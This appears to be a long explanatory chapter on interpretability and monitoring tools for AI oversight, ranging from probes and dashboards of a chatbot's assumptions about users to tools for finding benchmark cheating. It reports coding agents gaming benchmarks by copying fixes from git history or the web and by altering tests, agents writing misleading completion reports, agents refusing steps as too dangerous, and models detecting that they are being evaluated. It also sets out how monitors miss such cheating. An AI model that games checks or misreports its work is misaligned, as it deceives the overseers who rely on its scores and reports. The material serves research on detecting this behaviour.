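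The system consists of two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at a given token and generates a description in ordinary language. The other, the reconstructor, estimates the numbers from that description alone. The two copies train together, with a reward based on how close the estimates are to the original numbers.

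Suppose the real activations are (2, 0, 1). The reconstructor turns a precise description into (1.8, 0.1, 1.1), which has a squared error of 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. It turns a vague one into (1, 1, 1), which has an error of 2. The verbalizer therefore learns to write more informative descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that the early descriptions are not insightful but become more informative as reconstruction improves.

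This reward doesn't require the description to be true. If the verbalizer adds a false detail and the reconstructor ignores it, the reconstruction error stays the same. A fluent sentence is also easier to believe than a list of neurons, whose odd entries make a reader hesitate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, and they checked their main findings with other methods.

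The most important of these came from tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, where the descriptions sometimes indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it had not said so. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use, so good behaviour in those cases is weaker evidence of safety. Someone who read only the model's replies and written reasoning would not have known to discount that behaviour.

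In another evaluation, AI agents had to discover what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. The result doesn't show how well people would do. The researchers released their code along with trained systems for several open models, and Neuronpedia now offers them beside its attribution graphs.

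### From explaining models to watching them

On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was turning from seeking a complete account of how models work to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while translation into text was making good progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) described a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

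One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. The addition example was harmless because only the model's explanation was wrong, not its answer. An inaccurate explanation matters more when a model breaks into a computer system or tries to conceal a forbidden action, and Lindsey mentions real incidents of both kinds. Investigators then need to know what led the model to act, and its explanation may not help.

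A model's internal activity can also trigger an automatic alarm. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that look for one known pattern in a model's activations. It found a clear internal signal when models were gaming their tasks, and the probes could detect it in real time. A probe is fast enough to check every run but, like any automatic test, finds only what it was designed to find. A written description of the activity could mention something unexpected, but a person or another model has to read it. Some prototypes also show internal readouts to chatbot users.

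Anthropic already runs monitors based on translation into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

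## A dashboard of what a chatbot assumes about its user

Neuron lists and attribution graphs take time and some training to read. A group at Harvard built a simpler tool, TalkTuner, for ordinary chatbot users. Chen, Wu and colleagues present it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). Bars beside the chat show the model's internal estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and update as the conversation goes on. According to an article from the Berkman Klein Center (2025), mentioning a transistor radio might be enough for the model to classify the user as an "older adult".

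A chatbot's answers can depend on what it assumes about the user. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, give the example of someone who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro, which is probably what the person wants. But a model might give a beginner worse programming advice, and the beginner would have no way of knowing that others got better answers.

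### Reading the estimates

To find such estimates inside a model, the researchers needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. They had the language models GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play the users, and collected a few thousand conversations for each attribute. They then ran these through the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat and recorded its internal activity, which is a list of 5,120 numbers per token at each layer.

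A linear probe reads one attribute from this list:

p = σ(θ · x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

Here x is the list of activations and θ is a list of weights of the same length. The dot product θ · x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into a probability. There is one probe for each possible value, such as "lower", "middle" and "upper" for socioeconomic status. Training adjusts the weights until the probe gives high probabilities to conversations labeled with its value and low ones to the rest.

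Suppose x has only three numbers, (2, 1, 1), and the weights for "lower" are (0.6, 0, −0.8). The total is 1.2 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the probability is 60%.

Each attribute has two kinds of probe. The probes behind the bars read the model's activations after an added question about the user, while those behind the controls read them at the end of the user's message. The table shows the accuracy of both. The last column, from *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), shows the accuracy of an ordinary text classifier trained on the same conversations. The classifier uses the frequencies of words and short strings of letters, without a language model.

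| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest value | Probes for the bars | Probes for the controls | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 91% | 92% |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 95% | 96% |

The probes are highly accurate, but the last column shows that a program could identify the role-played users from their wording, without access to the model's internals. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out that the model has an internal representation of the user. Better evidence has to come from changing the activations and observing how the answers change.

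### Changing the estimates

When a user sets a bar to a new value, the software shifts the model's activations in the direction of the matching control probe:

x′ = x + N × θ

N sets the strength of the push. In the small example, a push of 2 towards "lower" changes (2, 1, 1) to (3.2, 1, −0.6). The total rises from 0.4 to 2.4 and the probability from 60% to 92%.

This rise doesn't show that the model uses the attribute, because adding θ to x always increases θ · x, even if the model ignores the attribute completely. Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the estimate changed the model's answers. They wrote questions whose answers might reasonably depend on the user, generated pairs of answers with the estimate pushed in different directions, and had GPT-4 judge which answer suited which kind of user. GPT-4 usually matched them correctly. The control probes steered the answers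 better than the probes behind the bars, which were more accurate, so the dashboard uses one set of weights to display an estimate and another to change it when the user corrects it.

The test shows that pushing the model along these directions can change its answers. But a strong enough push may produce behaviour that would never occur naturally, so the test doesn't establish that the model's own estimate of the user shaped a particular reply.

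### Nineteen people and a shorter holiday

In the user study, 19 people asked the chatbot for help choosing an outfit for a friend's birthday party, planning a trip, and designing an exercise plan. They tried an ordinary chat window, a version with the bars, and one with bars and controls.

In one conversation, a participant asked about a ten-day trip to the Maldives. When the participant set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot produced an eight-day itinerary for the same request without mentioning the change. Suggesting a cheaper hotel might have been helpful, but the chatbot should not have changed the length of the trip. A user whom the model had wrongly classed as poor would have received only the shorter plan, with nothing to compare it to. The control works like the What-If Tool here, except that the user changes what the model assumes instead of changing an input.

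Several participants found biased answers in this way, and many had not expected a chatbot to form such estimates at all. Accurate estimates raised their trust by making the system seem more competent, while stereotyped answers lowered it. Some were uneasy about a program working out their age or social class from small talk, but they generally preferred seeing the estimates to having them hidden. They also valued being able to correct a wrong estimate, and the controls made them feel more in charge of the chatbot.

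These are the impressions of a small group in a supervised session. The study doesn't show how often people would look at the bars after a month, or whether typing "my budget is high" would have worked as well. One disadvantage of typing is that users must first suspect that the chatbot has assumed something else.

### Does the model act on what the probe detects?

Choi and colleagues inferred what a model assumes about its user from how it behaves. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model recommends an office in Tokyo, it is treating the person as a resident of Japan. They call this a revealed belief, and they trained another language model to predict it from the activations of Llama-3.1.

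On real conversations from people who had stated their gender, this decoder matched the stated gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking Llama to guess. Both figures are far below the 94% for role-played users. The decoder matched the gender implied by Llama's later answers more often, 73% of the time. It was therefore a better guide to the model's assumptions than to the person, as a dashboard of those assumptions should be.

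But the model's assumptions changed with the request. When the researchers asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman, whoever the user was. Other requests did not have this bias. A single bar labelled "gender" wrongly implies that the model has one estimate and uses it for every request.

Probes trained on artificial conversations may also fail on natural ones. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for three newer open models on prompts that contained explicit cues about the user. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, where 1 is perfect, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. For the natural conversations, the correct answer was the one the model gave when asked multiple-choice questions about the user. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about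 0.7. The study did not test the dashboard's own probes, but their training data have the same weakness, so it would be better to train a new dashboard's probes on real conversations.

Holmov and colleagues also developed a more effective way to change an estimate. They compress the model's activations into 128 numbers, and train the compression so that a second copy of the model can use those numbers to give the same answers about the user without seeing the conversation. In Llama, adjusting these numbers changed the chosen attribute in 78% of cases, compared with 21% for adjusting the raw activations. But it also changed the other 12 attributes 37% of the time on average. A user who corrects one estimate would therefore shift four or five others, and a dashboard with four bars would not show most of those shifts.

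### Stereotypes and wrong guesses

Accurate estimates can also cause problems. A woman who corrects the gender bar from male to female may get advice based on the model's stereotype of women, which could suit her less well than the earlier advice. The probes probably learned a similar stereotype, because they were trained on users invented by language models. The display also offers only two genders, so some people can't correct it. Most users probably want a way to make the model disregard an attribute, which moving a bar from one value to another doesn't do.

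Wrong estimates are likely at the start of a chat, when the chatbot has little information about the user. The three models Holmov and colleagues studied default to a male, European, middle-income user. Showing this default as a bar could offend a user who takes it as a judgement of something they wrote. A display could avoid this by leaving the bar blank until the estimate moves away from the default.

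The dashboard also partly creates a privacy problem. A model that adapts to its users without recording why leaves no list of their attributes, but a probe turns the model's internal activity into a profile that a company could store or sell. Holmov and colleagues warn against using such readouts to make decisions about individuals.

### Current models and newer displays

The estimates still matter in current models. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the identities of 280 people through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. With well-known AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said. The largest effects came mostly from safety researchers. The team also compared one of these researchers with ordinary users across 24 models from several companies. Nearly all the models shifted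 in the same direction, though mostly by small amounts. Some models, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, but the newest GPT and Claude models in the comparison almost never did, so reading their reasoning would not have revealed the effect. The dashboard would not show it either, because none of its four bars covers whether the user is a famous researcher.

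Claude Code keeps some of its information about the user in memory files that collect facts over time. The user can read and correct these files, but they contain only what the software wrote down, not what the model infers from the conversation. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a "Latent Mirror" to connect the written facts with the model's inferences. Someone who wondered why an assistant kept suggesting low-salt recipes could see the past conversations and internal features behind the suggestions, then switch off the assumption. The Latent Mirror is a design idea that nobody has tested on users.

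*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes a working successor that displays the chatbot's character instead of the user's. People write instructions for an emotional support chatbot and see a forecast of its traits, such as empathy or sycophancy, before talking to it. The researchers averaged a model's activations over responses that showed a trait, did the same for responses that showed its opposite, and took the difference as the trait's direction. The forecast depends on how far the user's instructions move the activations along that direction. A circular chart shows each trait as a wedge, with longer wedges for stronger traits.

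In an experiment with 80 people, some saw the chart and others did not. Their own predictions differed from the forecasts on 11 of 15 traits, which suggests that they needed help. Seeing the chart did not change how they revised their instructions, but it did increase their trust in the chatbot, which is worrying for a display meant to warn people about sycophancy. The quality of the forecasts also varied by trait. In tests on artificial instructions, a trait's intended strength explained up to 90% of the variation in scores for some traits, but only 34% for the tendency to make things up.

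### Showing how sure the chatbot is

Many users would find a bar showing whether an answer is likely to be true more useful than one showing their age, and probes might supply it. Garg also re-examined probes that separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while a text classifier trained on the same comparisons did no better than chance. However, a chatbot's answers are usually longer and more complex than these statements.

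In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared three ways of showing a language model's uncertainty: for each token, for each relationship stated in the answer, and for the answer as a whole. Marking tokens made people agree with the AI more, possibly because the unmarked words looked as if somebody had checked them, but it didn't make people better at detecting errors. The other two displays lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. With the relationship display, people also clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the uncertainty estimates as a substitute for checking, although the estimates came from the same system as the answer.

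Linking an answer to its evidence avoids that circularity, but it helps only the people who open the links. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that connects each claim in a chatbot's answer about research papers to the supporting passages. The study's 26 participants trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on its answers did not change significantly. Many were short of time and edited little, so they had few opportunities to act on their caution. According to research summarised in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people identify incorrect answers, but citations can also raise trust when the sources barely support the claim.

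## Coding agents that copied answers from version history

Commit0 is a benchmark for coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct programs on their own. Each agent gets a real software library with most of the code deleted and has to write the missing parts. The library used to come with its git history, which stores every earlier version of the code, so an agent could find the deleted code with a command or two and copy it back.

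Some coding agents copied answers from version history and were scored as if they had written the code themselves. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University discovered the problem in early 2026 with a tool that helps a reviewer find unexpected behaviour without specifying in advance what to look for. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes the tool and its results.

The transcripts recorded the copying, but the runs of 15 models contained 18,503 actions, too many to read. A language model might also have missed the copying. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent on another benchmark using the command "git log" to find the official fix. The model described this as a routine step and identified the problem only after they explained the loophole. This was a single example, but the mistake is understandable because honest programmers run "git log" every day.

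### Turning transcripts into a map

Hodoscope first splits each transcript into actions. An action is one use of a tool, such as opening a file or running a test, together with the result. A language model then summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason.

| Action | Summary |
|---|---|
| Print lines 360 to 380 of a file in the Django library | Read a range of lines from a source file, for inspecting surrounding logic |
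| Search every Python file for "def resolve" | Searched the codebase for a function definition, for locating the implementation |
| Move a file that does not exist | Failed to move a file into a folder, for preparing the folder |

The summaries leave out file and library names. Including them would group actions by project, with all the Django actions together, but the reviewer wants to see groups of similar behaviour.

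The program converts each summary into an embedding and uses t-SNE to place it on a map. While drawing the map, it duplicates actions from the smaller groups so that a model with many actions doesn't dominate the layout. A group is usually all of one model's actions, but it can also be one model's actions on one kind of task.

Next, the program estimates how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map. It does this by placing a small smooth hill over every action and averaging the hills. The density difference for group g at position p is

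Δ(g, p) = f(g, p) − [sum of f(h, p) over all other groups h] / (K − 1)

Here f is a group's density and K is the number of groups. Suppose three models have densities of 0.06, 0.01 and 0.02 at one spot. The second and third average 0.015, so the difference for the first model is 0.06 − 0.015 = 0.045. For the second model, it is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. The map colours positive differences red and negative ones blue, so this spot is red when the reviewer selects the first model and blue when they select the second. Each group's density adds up to 1 over the whole map, so a model doesn't turn an area red merely by taking more actions.

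Finally, a person clicks on points in the red areas, reads the original actions and decides whether anything is wrong. This step is essential, partly because t-SNE can create false clusters or hide real ones.

Reviewers who would rather have a list can read the actions in a suggested order. The program starts with the action with the highest weight, which depends on the density difference. It then repeatedly adds the action with the highest score, which is its weight times its distance from the nearest action already on the list. An action with a weight of 1 at a distance of 0.1 scores 0.1, while one with a weight of 0.5 at a distance of 0.8 scores 0.4 and comes first. This keeps the reviewer from reading twenty nearly identical actions in a row.

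### Scores before and after the repair

Selecting the model MiniMax-M2.5 on the Commit0 map turned a cluster of git commands red. The agent had looked through the git history, found the version with the original code and copied it. A simple rule that the researchers wrote afterwards classified 163 of its 940 actions, or 17%, as exploiting the history.

OpenHands, which ran the tests, changed the set-up so that agents receive only the latest version of each library. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) reports the results for five models.

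| Model | Score before | Score after | Running time before | Running time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

Every score is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark had only 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight tasks to three, and each of the others solved two fewer. An agent's results can easily vary by a task or two between runs, and Neubig doesn't report a second run with the history left in place. The evidence of copying is therefore strong for MiniMax-M2.5, which also took nearly four times as long once it had to write the code itself. It is weaker for the others, especially DeepSeek's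 model, which became faster.

Neubig blames the benchmark's set-up, not MiniMax-M2.5, for the model's use of an available shortcut. Looking through a project's history is good practice in ordinary programming, but it was a problem here because the score was supposed to measure how well the agent could write code.

### Two known problems and the reading saved

Zhong and colleagues also tried Hodoscope on two problems that people had already found. One was on ImpossibleBench, which gives agents coding tasks they can't solve honestly, so any agent that passes must have cheated. The researchers compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the solvable originals. Hodoscope showed separate clusters for changing the tests, adding special cases to satisfy them, and keeping hidden variables for the same purpose.

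The other problem involved iQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose first results on the benchmark SWE-bench came from an outdated set-up. Agents in SWE-bench try to fix real bugs, and the old set-up included later versions of the code in which programmers had already fixed them. iQuest's map had a cluster of "git log" commands that distinguished it from the maps of four other models, although these commands were only 79 of the model's 4,006 actions.

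The researchers describe both rediscoveries as blind, but two of the team had helped create ImpossibleBench, and the team had adjusted the summary instructions using harmless actions from it. The iQuest result is the better test, because they hadn't tuned any part of the tool on the iQuest data.

In each of the three cases, the researchers needed less than ten minutes and read no more than 12 actions. They also measured how far down the suggested list the first clear case of cheating appeared, and repeated the measurement with parts of the method removed. The table shows averages over ten trials, each with a new map and a random half of the actions.

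| Version | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any use of density | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With cheaper, older language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Standard outlier detection | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The full method reached the first case of cheating 6 to 23 times sooner than a random order did. This saved little work on Commit0, where cheating was so common that a reviewer opening MiniMax-M2.5's actions at random would have found a case by about the sixth action. The method was much more useful on ImpossibleBench, where only 1.1% of the actions matched the researchers' strict definition of cheating.

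The method is built around comparing groups, but the comparison made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two cases, starting with the densest parts of the cheating model's own map worked almost as well. Summaries mattered most for iQuest. The method also worked well with cheaper models, which suggests that it doesn't need a powerful summariser. Even with the default models, processing the 11,855 actions in the iQuest comparison cost only about $35.

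These figures leave out two difficulties. The lists covered only the group in which cheating had occurred, while a reviewer of Commit0 would have had 15 models to check. They also assume that the reviewer recognises cheating as soon as it appears, but someone who reads a single "git log" command may well dismiss it as routine, as Claude did, and might need to see several before noticing a pattern.

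### Starting from a question

Docent was built by the same lab as Monitor. A user usually starts with a question, and might ask for cases where an agent needed the internet and couldn't reach it. A language model then searches the transcripts for matches and groups them. The user can also change something in a saved run and restart the agent from that point.

*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes using Docent to examine GPT-4o on InterCode, a set of computer security puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text. GPT-4o tried each of 79 tasks five times and succeeded in 68.6% of attempts. The researchers asked Docent to group the reasons the agent got stuck. Many involved missing software, so they asked which programs the agent had tried to use. After they installed the missing packages and turned on internet access, they ran the test again and the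 solve rate rose to 78%.

GPT-4o still failed 11 tasks on every attempt. The researchers checked these by hand and found that four were broken. One was to identify the owner of an internet address, which had changed hands since the task was written. The agent solved five of the other seven after a hint or a correction to its code. A benchmark score therefore doesn't distinguish between failures with different causes.

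Restarting an agent is a convenient way to test an explanation. On Cybench, a harder set of security puzzles, Meng and colleagues searched for unintended shortcuts and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had read an answer from a configuration file left in the agent's workspace. When they removed the answer from what the model saw, the model failed ten times in a row. They acknowledge that Docent's summaries often contain false positives.

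Inspect Scout applies more formal checks. The UK AI Security Institute built it with Meridian Labs, according to the institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. Each scanner in the tool checks every transcript for one defined thing, such as a refusal or a sign that the model has detected that it is being tested. A scanner can be a simple word search or a set of instructions for a language model.

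*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a process for using it:

1. Decide what the analysis is for. In the example, a model had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench, and the researchers wanted to know whether they could trust the score.
2. Collect the transcripts in a database and remove incomplete runs.
3. Read some of them. In several, the agent had declined to take a step because it was "too dangerous".
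4. Turn the general question into signs that a scanner can detect, here direct and indirect refusals.
5. Build the scanner. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals, so the researchers had a language model sort the transcripts into four categories.
6. Compare the results with human labels. The scanner chose the right category for 99% of 400 transcripts. This check also revealed agents that gave up by claiming a task was impossible, so the researchers widened their definition of an indirect refusal.
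7. Use the results, for example by repeating the runs in which the agent refused.

Scanners are less accurate when the question is harder. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built to find runs in which the agent had access to the answer. It found 70% of the cases that human graders confirmed when it used GPT-5.4, and 42% when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The published scores imply that about 60% of GPT-5.4's flags and about 40% of Sonnet's were false alarms. The paper's scanners flagged nearly every run on one security benchmark, probably because looking for hidden information was part of the task. They also found agents copying fixes from the git history in SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench tasks.

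These tools can do some of what Hodoscope does. A broad question can reveal unexpected behaviour, as when Meng and colleagues asked whether GPT-4o had done anything irrelevant and found it writing nonsense about "chestnut facts". Newer versions of Docent can also compare two models on the same tasks, according to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*. But Docent relies on a language model to decide which behaviour is worth reporting. In Hodoscope, the language model only writes the summaries, so Hodoscope can show a reviewer an action that the model would have judged harmless.

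### What the map can miss

Hodoscope works best when cheating is more common in one group than in the others. If every model copies from the history equally often, the density difference is close to zero and nothing turns red. This could become a serious problem as copying spreads. The coding company Cursor had a language model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another bug-fixing benchmark. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs. A reviewer comparing several models that copy this often might see little difference between them. An older model such as Claude Opus 4.6 would be a better comparison, because it seems to have gained almost nothing from looking up answers.

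This method can also miss very rare behaviour. If one agent cheats once, its action is a single dot that may not form a visible cluster, however serious it was.

The summaries can also omit the detail that shows an agent cheated. In one task that Mohl and colleagues examined, an agent had to run three programs and report the label of the orange line in the resulting chart. Instead, it read the label in the chart-drawing program's source file. Hodoscope would probably summarise this as reading lines from a source file, and the dot would appear among thousands of honest actions with the same description. A reviewer could click on the dot to see the original text, but would have no reason to pick that one.

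Unusual behaviour may also be legitimate; for example, one model may have its own way of finding bugs. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own SWE-bench Verified transcripts for agents that had looked at later versions of the code. Claude Opus 4 had done so in some runs but never saw the official solution to the bug it was fixing, so a rule that counted every such look as copying would have flagged those runs wrongly.

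### From a discovery to an automatic check

Once a reviewer has found a form of cheating, a program can look for it in future runs. The rule that Zhong and colleagues wrote for Commit0 searches for a few git commands, such as "git log" and "git show". It takes almost no compute to run, but it flags innocent uses of those commands and misses any agent that reads the history in another way.

Another approach checks the submitted fix instead of the agent's actions. SWE-bench (2025) describes a script that removes comments and other unimportant differences from each submitted fix, then checks whether it contains the official fix word for word. If a model's fixes often match exactly, it may have copied them. However, an agent could avoid this check by renaming a variable, and two programmers may well write the same one-line fix independently.

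A language model can judge less clear-cut cases if its instructions show what to look for. Zhong and colleagues picked six examples of cheating from Hodoscope's clusters and added them to the instructions of four models that judged runs on ImpossibleBench. The judges' original instructions were already to look for cheating and never to accept changes to the tests.

| Judge | AUC without examples | AUC with examples |
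|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The examples helped the two weakest judges but made the strongest, GPT-5.4-mini, worse. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of honest runs, it caught 86% of the cheating without the examples and 58% with them. The researchers suggest that it may have concentrated on the patterns in the examples and relied less on its own reasoning. Anyone who gives an automatic judge examples of a newly discovered kind of cheating should therefore retest its accuracy on cases with known answers, including other kinds of cheating.

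CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a more elaborate check. Several language models read each transcript along with the intended solution and a list of known forms of cheating, with examples of what does and doesn't count. The list also has an "other" category for forms of cheating not listed. The models rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and the system reports cases with an average of at least 5. People then confirmed each reported case of successful cheating. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, giving the models the intended solution made the system more reliable. This makes sense, because it is hard to tell that an agent has copied the answer without knowing the answer.

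A sudden jump in a benchmark score can also be a sign of cheating. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Martin recalls that the SWE-Bench Pro score of a model in training at the AI company Poolside rose by 20% over one weekend, with no similar gain on other benchmarks. The team suspected cheating and found that the model was, among other tricks, searching the git history. They noticed the jump without a map, but this method works only when cheating changes a score suddenly.

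Where possible, it is better to prevent agents from copying answers than to monitor them for it. Cursor built a stricter test environment that deletes the git history before the agent starts and blocks internet access except to sites that supply software packages. In this environment, Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Deleting the history alone would have prevented much less copying, because Opus had found the fix on the web in 57% of the audited runs and in the history in only 9%.

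Opus lost only 14 points, although it had retrieved the answers to more than half of all the tasks. It could evidently solve most of those tasks without help, so copying raised its score far less than the share of copied answers suggests. Both figures are useful, since the share of copied answers shows what the agent does when it has the chance to copy, and the point loss shows how well it can program.

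Cursor's stricter environment may still have a gap because it allows access to package sites. CAISI found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes used such a site to install the newest version of the library it was supposed to fix, then read the corrected code. After closing one loophole, a tester should also map the new runs, because the agent may have found another source for the answer.

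## Following a long-running agent step by step

Searching thousands of transcripts can show how agents behave in general, but someone who has given one agent an hour's work needs to follow that particular run to see what the agent did, how it spent its time, which files it produced and where it failed. They must also decide whether to intervene, for example by correcting the agent, stopping it or restarting it from an earlier step.

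The quickest way to learn what an agent did is to read the message it writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The software around the agent records the log automatically, so the agent doesn't choose what goes into it. A typical session had 59 actions and a final message with four claims. On average, the messages referred to about one action in eleven.

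Any summary leaves out most of the log, but some also contained claims that the log didn't support. One agent reported that all tests passed, although it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge its changes) that does not appear in its log.

The reports may also drift towards what the agent had planned to do. The researchers measured this as

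drift = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

R, P and L are the series of steps in the report, the plan and the log. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, and |R| is the number of steps in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test, but reads it and then edits it twice. If it reports reading, editing and testing, all three reported steps match the plan and two match the log, so the drift is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

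Drift was higher in sessions where the agent departed further from its plan. Part of this result follows from the formula. When the log contains every planned step in order, the report can't match the plan better than the log, so drift can't be above zero. The sessions with the largest departures are better evidence, and in those sessions the typical report matched the abandoned plan more closely than the log.

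### AgentGUI's views of a run

AgentGUI (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) is a free tool from ETH Zürich for watching and directing agents. Its dashboard is drawn as a pixel-art office where each agent has a desk. The software splits an agent's transcript into events: the model's reasoning, its other text, each tool call and each result. It shows the run in four different views.

| View | What it shows | What a user can learn |
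|---|---|---|
| Activity feed | Events in order, with a distinct look for each type | What the agent did |
| Overview | A timeline of how long each activity took | Where the time went |
| Console | The commands and code that the agent ran | Which steps failed |
| Debug log | Each call to the language model and its size | Why a run is slow or expensive |

A separate tab lists the files the agent has written and previews them. If the agent hands part of the task to helper agents, they appear as small figures beside its desk, each with its own transcript.

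Users can interrupt the agent with a message, edit its task description or switch it to a different model. They can also leave the checking to an automated manager, a language model that breaks the task into criteria and searches the transcript and files for evidence that each has been met. The manager then marks the task as solved or sends the agent back with comments.

Zhao and colleagues tested the manager on agents that had to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient's records. In 50 runs with each model size, one audit raised the completion rate from 10% to 26% for the smallest model and from 92% to 98% for the largest. The scoring program checked only that the files existed, not that their contents were right. The experiment also had no comparison group of agents that got another turn without the manager's comments, so it can't show how much those comments mattered.

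### A study with eight participants

The researchers tested the views by asking eight people questions about finished runs, 14 or 15 per run. Each participant used AgentGUI for one run and Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the same agents, for another. Half started with AgentGUI. The runs lasted 19 to 40 minutes. In some, the agent trained an image classifier, and in others it improved a prompt for answering medical questions.

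| | AgentGUI | Hermes Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 90 s | 145 s |
| Correct answers | 93% | 80% |

Because the study had only eight participants, the researchers used an exact test. They calculated the difference between each participant's average times on the two interfaces. If the interface made no difference, each of these eight numbers was equally likely to have the opposite sign, which gives 2⁸ = 256 equally likely combinations. Six of these produce an average difference at least as large as the observed one, so p = 6/256 = 0.023. A count of six is possible only if seven participants were faster with AgentGUI and one was slower. The p-value would stay below the usual cut-off of 0.05 whichever participant was left out.

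The accuracy result is less secure. Its p-value is 8/256, or 0.031, but the researchers caution that a low score of 50% on the older dashboard affected it. If this was one participant's overall score, the other seven averaged about 84% on that dashboard. Without this participant, there would be only 128 combinations. Eight would still be as extreme as the real result, so p would rise to about 0.06.

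The study is reasonable evidence that people can look things up faster in AgentGUI. Participants saved the most time on questions about output files (74 seconds) and time (59 seconds). The older dashboard gives only the time of each message, so participants had to work out durations themselves. But AgentGUI's makers wrote the questions, and the five kinds of question closely match its displays. They also describe their participants as rather homogeneous.

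The study didn't test whether people would intervene at the right moment, which is a separate skill from finding information quickly. In one run, the agent had written the answers to the practice questions into its prompt, which the task forbade. It scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the final test. A reader who found the prompt file quickly would still need to recognise those answers as cheating.

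### Comparing repeated runs

The same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, and viewing only one run doesn't show where the two diverged. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lines up repeated runs by milestones, such as "found the share price". The actions are hard to line up because one run may find the price on a website and another by writing a script.

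InconLens works on systems in which one agent gives instructions to the others. It converts these instructions into embeddings and starts a new stage wherever two consecutive instructions differ sharply. A language model then proposes a milestone for each stage, and the developer edits the list. The main chart shows the runs as bands flowing from milestone to milestone. Green bands show runs that succeeded, red bands show runs that failed, and orange bands show runs that failed at first but recovered. Thicker bands represent more runs.

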